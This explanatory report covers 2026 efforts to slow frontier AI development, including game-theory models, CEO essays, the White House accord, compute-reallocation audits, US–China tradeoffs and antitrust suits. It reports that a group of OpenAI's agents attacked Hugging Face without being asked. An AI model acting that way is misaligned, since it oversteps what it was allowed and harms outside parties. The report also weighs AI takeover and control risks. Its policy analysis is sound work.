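These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing on capability research, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25 per cent, a common rule still reduces it substantially, to 4 per cent. The model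 also omits the revenue that companies lose when they take computing away from customers, a cost that might slow them anyway.

In Gan's model, companies choose once and cannot react if a rival cheats, and a voluntary promise to slow down fails. Such a promise can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether real companies can keep one depends largely on how quickly they can detect cheating and respond.

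### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. By September, 1,386 of them had signed it.

Anthropic's chief executive followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei argued that a more capable group that was equally hard to control could cause catastrophic damage. He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling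 dangerous ones.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

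Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. It would make a later slowdown easier to verify, but it does not itself limit speed.

Other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, such statements can matter even when they aren't binding, because a company is more likely to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same.

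On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page voluntary pact, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

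Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because it has no penalties or speed limit and so leaves each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before. The accord's audits could still reduce risk by making the companies more careful, and they could give outsiders some of the access that a later agreement on speed would need. However, the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results.

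In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and thought careful developers could make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If careful development is not enough, slowing down only postpones the danger.

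On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

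Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at its work without improving its ability to predict text. Naval treaties had a similar weakness because they limited battleships but left Britain and the United States free to compete in cruisers.

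Frontier AI progress had not slowed by November. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's capability index. This does not prove that either company broke its promises, because the models were probably in development before September and most of the promises concerned evaluators and audits. OpenAI has lost some time, but mainly because of setbacks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed it by weeks to months.

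### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Rivals that agree to slow down need to know what the chips in each other's data centres are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing, in four stages:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, which model it used and how long it took.
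2. It sorts the jobs into capability research and other uses, and converts different kinds of chips into a common unit.
3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An independent auditor checks them.

Companies would then move computing from capability research to customers and safety work. In the proposal's example, the share of computing used for capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. This slowdown would cost companies less than leaving their expensive chips idle, because the chips would still earn revenue.

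Sorting the experiments is the hardest stage, because many make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all of these as capability research, which closes a loophole but also puts useful safety work under the cap. A company could also rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its logs. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with a cap of 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. That would be a serious breach, but still only about a third of the original 64 per cent.

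Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A cap on research's share of computing only causes a delay, because total computing keeps growing. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 per cent of the total after about 13 months equals 64 per cent of the total at the start. To hold research at a constant level, the cap would have to halve every six months, or governments would have to limit the number of chips.

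### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, whose best models were four to seven months behind the frontier from late 2025 to mid-2026. If American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese companies did not, China could take the lead. People who expect a lead in AI to bring military superiority see this as the main reason to keep racing.

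Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is computing power rather than its models' lead of a few months. The United States has about nine units of AI computing for every one in China. If China used half of its unit for research, an American company could match that with half a unit. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, 17 times China's remaining 0.5.

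More computing also speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If both companies start with 64 per cent of their computing in capability research, the American one could cut its share to about 18 per cent and still do as much research as its rival. The 15 per cent cap would leave it slightly behind. The United States could therefore slow down by roughly this much and stay about level, but it would fall behind if it almost stopped research.

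The American lead may also be less secure than it looks, because China could copy or steal models. Parrack argues that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. It might also prevent some accidents like those that have already delayed OpenAI, in which case slowing down would lose less time than it seems to.

The argument depends on American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If smuggling or China's own factories reduced the ratio from nine to three, an American company could no longer slow down much without losing its advantage in research. China might also pool its companies' computing while American companies kept theirs separate. Even if the ratio stayed at nine, having more AI systems may not make up for having slightly worse ones. It would in a contest where each side's success depends on the total work its AI can do, but perhaps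 not in one where the first country to find a decisive weakness in the other's defences wins.

If both countries slowed down, neither would have to rely on these estimates. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

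China also has a reason to distrust the offer. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls that preserve the American advantage in computing. Before 1914, Germany refused an agreement that would have made its naval inferiority permanent. The comparison is imperfect because a bigger British fleet did not endanger Britain, whereas the United States and China could both suffer if either lost control of its AI. Each government's willingness to slow down therefore depends on how seriously it takes that danger as well as on its position in the race.

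### Competition law and the protection of incumbents

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety together, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

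Even if the danger is real, it is reasonable to suspect that an agreement to slow down serves the companies that make it. AI companies that agreed to spend less on new models could keep more for themselves at their customers' expense, like two trees that both stayed short. Gan suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, and notes that US guidance already weighs the benefits of some joint standards against their harm to competition. A limit on capability research would free computing for customers, who might get cheaper or faster service from existing models while they waited longer for better ones.

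Critics also doubt that the leading companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. A leader has an interest in rules that keep others from catching up, but it can also have good reason to fear the technology, and its motives do not settle whether the danger exists.

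How much a slowdown protects the leaders depends on the kind of rule. Expensive audits for every developer would burden small companies most, while a cap on only the frontier companies would give smaller ones a chance to catch up. Among the frontier companies, a cap on the share of computing used for research would favour the one with the most chips, because 15 per cent of a larger total allows more research. A cap on the amount of computing used for research would treat them more equally, but the company with the most chips would give up the most.
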